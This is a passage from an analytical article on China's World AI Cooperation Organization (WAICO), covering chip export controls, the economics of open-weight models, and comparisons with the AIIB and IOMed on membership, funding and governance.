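American export controls came up in Shanghai far more often than tariffs. The most frequent request Graylin heard was for the US government to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. WAICO can't do that. It also can't supply the chips that the controls block, because no member makes chips as advanced as the ones Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia.

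Some members could help China less directly, through access to advanced chips. According to Graylin, Chinese labs still train their best models mostly on Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class hardware, which they use through partners abroad. Malaysia, a WAICO signatory, has many data centers with Nvidia chips, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown there with hard drives full of training data. There is no sign that WAICO is involved in such arrangements. If it were, Washington would have a reason to tighten its rules for Malaysia.

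The reply is therefore mostly political. Vaknin contrasts an American strategy of controlling chips and supply chains with a Chinese one of offering cheap models, training and open membership. This contrast helps China present the controls as an attempt to keep poorer countries from developing. He thinks the message will persuade few Western governments and likens it to Xi's defense of free trade at Davos in 2017, which the West received with considerable skepticism.

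### Can China afford to give its models away?

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, sees a flaw in the commercial side of this strategy. In her CEIAS essay, she argues that China hopes to overtake American companies by making open-weight models the world's default. Free weights spread quickly in countries where cost matters more than a slightly higher test score, and they limit what American companies can charge.

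But they also limit what Chinese companies can charge. If Moonshot AI raised its price for using Kimi K3, a customer could run the model itself or find a cheaper company to host it. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the servers, leaving little to pay for training the next model. García Herrero adds that price wars inside China, called *neijuan* or "involution", reduce profits further. She fears that the companies Beijing relies on for its ambitions may become too weak financially to keep competing.

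Her evidence is that investors have sold Chinese technology shares even as the labs kept announcing advances. Share prices fall for many reasons, and she cites no company accounts. But Graylin supports her main point, reporting that text models earn little revenue in China, although customers there do pay to generate video.

The usual reply is that a company can give away the model and charge for something else. In comments that He summarizes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his company's low running costs let it publish its weights and still make money. Cloud companies can charge for computing time, hardware makers can sell servers designed for Chinese models, and contractors can build and maintain a ministry's systems. Graylin found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs.

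This works better for some companies than for others. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry builds a service on K3. The money for servers would go to whichever company the ministry rents them from, which could be Alibaba or an American company such as Amazon. Moonshot, which paid to train K3, could get nothing in either case. Alibaba can recover the cost of its own open models through its cloud business, but Moonshot and DeepSeek can't do this on nearly the same scale.

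The Chinese government could cover the losses. Graylin reports that the state already owns part of DeepSeek, and that the company's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Something similar happened with solar panels, where Chinese manufacturers took over most of the world market. The largest of them lost billions of dollars in 2024 after a long price war, yet China kept the industry. Solar companies at least collect money for every panel, however. State ownership can also put off foreign customers, so Chinese AI companies that plan to expand abroad often resist it, according to Graylin.

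García Herrero's argument therefore applies strongly to companies that only make models, but less so to China as a whole. It also gives labs a reason to keep their best weights private, which would remove what most attracts poorer countries.

### China's account: a public good

Chinese officials describe the effort differently. The *Guangming Daily* commentary that *Economic Daily* republished in November says that China set up WAICO to get practical things done, not as window dressing. It says that certain countries are building "digital high walls" while China builds a stage for everyone. The commentary calls AI an "international public good", a phrase Xi also uses.

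Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and the provider can't easily keep anyone from using it. Downloadable model weights come close to this, but China's 5,000 training places do not, because each place goes to one person and China decides how many there are. WAICO is more like a club that is easy to join. Any state may apply, but the Council has to approve the application, according to Magliveras.

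The claim can be true even though China benefits from the result. The United States lets the whole world use its GPS satellites for free, and they also serve the American military and American companies very well. It matters more whether China would keep sharing if doing so hurt its own interests, and its record on this is mixed. Officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the strongest models. China has also reportedly tried to stop AI specialists from leaving the country, and it forced the cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese roots that makes AI agents. These actions don't fit the commentary's account of how China behaves.

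### What Shanghai gets

Gu Jie of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences told the local outlet Knews that the choice of Shanghai for the headquarters was a recognition of the city's strength in AI. Gu also argued that AI rules need testing in real settings, such as hospitals and factories, and that Shanghai has many of them. Gu said the city's international ties would help spread Chinese ideas about governance to the rest of the world, a franker statement of national interest than the foreign ministry usually makes.

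Shanghai already hosts the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. SESEC sees WAICO as the southern counterpart to the World Data Organization in Beijing. The headquarters would create few jobs for a city of 25 million people, but Shanghai would benefit from having ministers, engineers and salespeople visit throughout the year, not only during the week of the conference.

### The bank: broad membership and real money

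The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lends money for projects such as railways, power lines and water systems. Xi proposed it in Jakarta on 2 October 2013. Fifty countries signed its founding treaty on 29 June 2015, and seven more signed by the end of the year. The treaty entered into force on 25 December, and the bank opened on 16 January 2016.

The Obama administration urged its allies not to join the bank, warning that it might lend with weak environmental and social safeguards. Britain decided to join anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy quickly followed. The United States and Japan never joined, but the bank still gained the broad membership hoped for, growing from 57 members to about 110.

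Fears that China would control the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank were partly justified. China holds about 26 percent of the votes, so it can block major decisions that need 75 percent, such as electing a president or changing the treaty. Both presidents so far have been Chinese. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. Canada froze its ties with the bank. The bank denied Pickard's claim and said its own review had found no evidence for it.

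The bank's lending looks much less like a tool of Chinese foreign policy. India has been its largest borrower, even though Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border in 2020. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although Beijing refused to condemn the invasion. By mid-2025 it had approved more than 300 projects worth about $60 billion, many of them co-financed with the World Bank or other established lenders.

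The bank had good reasons to behave conventionally. It raises money by selling bonds, and investors would demand higher interest if it lent for political reasons. It also has rich European shareholders who could complain or leave. WAICO will not sell bonds and has no rich European members.

WAICO has shown nothing comparable to what the AIIB had early on. Above all, the AIIB had committed capital. Its treaty set the total at $100 billion, of which China subscribed almost $30 billion, and members had to pay in a fifth of their shares. Every government could look up what it would pay and how many votes it would get, and European companies hoped to win contracts on the projects. Jin Liqun ran the bank's interim secretariat for more than a year before he became its first president.

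Even with that much money, WAICO might not attract the same countries. Israel joined the AIIB in 2015, but Vaknin advises it to stay out of WAICO. Vaknin argues that great-power rivalry was milder then and that infrastructure lending was never as central to that rivalry as AI is now.

### The mediation body: fast, with few Western friends

The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) helps governments and companies settle disputes by agreement. Its mediators can't impose a result. China and a group of other countries proposed it in 2022, and a preparatory office opened in Hong Kong in February 2023. Thirty-three countries signed the treaty on 30 May 2025. The treaty entered into force on 29 August, and the organization opened on 20 October.

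By then 37 countries had signed the treaty and eight had ratified it. Some signatories, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, have also signed the WAICO Agreement. No major Western country had signed the treaty, so IOMed has not attracted them as the bank did.

Critics doubted that a body so close to Beijing could be neutral. The choice of Teresa Cheng as its first secretary-general won't have reassured them. She is a respected arbitrator, but she was Hong Kong's justice secretary during the crackdown on the city's protests, and the United States sanctioned her in 2020. Still, both sides have to agree before a mediation can start, so a government that distrusts IOMed can refuse to use it. IOMed has been working for only a year, and most of its work is confidential, so it is not yet clear how many governments will refuse.

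| | AIIB | IOMed | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | 2 October 2013 | 2022 | 26 July 2025 |
| Treaty signed | 29 June 2015, by 50 countries | 30 May 2025, by 33 | 16 July 2026, by 29 |
| Proposal to signature | 635 days | More than two years | 355 days |
| Approved by China's legislature | 4 November 2015, after 128 days | 27 June 2025, after 28 days | 6 November 2026, after 113 days |
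| Ratifications needed | 10, with half the capital | 3 | 3 |
| Entry into force | 25 December 2015 | 29 August 2025 | No known report |
| Opening | 16 January 2016 | 20 October 2025 | Not yet |
| Growth | 57 founders to about 110 members | 33 signatories to 37 by its opening | 29 signatories to 38 |
| Votes | By capital and membership; China has about 26 percent | No shares or votes tied to capital | Two-thirds of members voting, if consensus fails |
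| Money | $100 billion in capital | No capital; Hong Kong provided the building | Dues and donations; no amounts known |
| First head | Jin Liqun, from China | Teresa Cheng, from Hong Kong | None known |

China moved from proposal to signature much faster with WAICO than with either of its earlier organizations. Since then, WAICO has progressed more slowly than IOMed, whose treaty had been in force for three weeks by the 113th day after its signing. IOMed opened 143 days after signing, and WAICO reaches the same point on 6 December 2026.

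IOMed's preparatory office probably explains most of the difference. Its staff had more than two years to arrange a building, draft procedures and persuade governments before anyone signed. China seems to have reversed the order with WAICO, getting the signatures first, in time for the Shanghai conference. The slower pace since July is therefore only weak evidence of trouble. WAICO is also ahead of where the AIIB was at the same stage in one respect, the vote in China's legislature.

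IOMed is the closer precedent of the two. Like IOMed, WAICO needs only three ratifications, offers no capital and has attracted no major Western country. If it develops in the same way, it will open soon after the third ratification, led by someone Beijing trusts, and grow slowly. But WAICO may attract members more easily, because it could offer them training and technology every year, while most governments do not need a mediator in a given year.

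### Who will run WAICO, and who will pay?

The headquarters will be in Shanghai, but no known announcement specifies a building, a secretary-general, staff numbers or a budget. State television said in July, in a report carried by Yicai, that China would work with the other founding members to get WAICO running as early as possible. Some time after the end of July, SESEC wrote that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

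According to Magliveras, the treaty has the Council elect its chairperson with regard to "equitable geographical distribution", which makes a chair from outside China quite likely. The head of the Secretariat, who would run the organization from day to day, will probably matter more. Magliveras doesn't describe how members choose that person.

Once WAICO has more than a handful of members, China will have less formal power there than it has at the AIIB. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, China would need twelve allies to block a proposal.

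WAICO will base its members' dues on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes, from one unit to fifty, and a half-unit class for the least developed countries. If China paid fifty units and the other 37 members averaged three each, China would pay 31 percent of the dues, though its economy makes up about two-thirds of the members' combined output. Adjusting for ability to pay could raise China's share. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues.

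Dues on this pattern might cover a modest secretariat. Computing centers or large training programs would cost far more, and He expects China to provide much of that money. The treaty bars the Council from accepting donations that would distort WAICO's purposes, but a gift is harder to turn down when a project has no other funding.

Donors strongly influence what an international organization does, according to an article on how to fund a global AI body in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Voluntary contributions make up more than three-quarters of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors reserve most of that money for purposes they choose. WAICO could easily come to rely on voluntary contributions too, with China as its main donor. China might then decide which projects went ahead, even if it paid less than a third of the dues and held only one of 38 votes.
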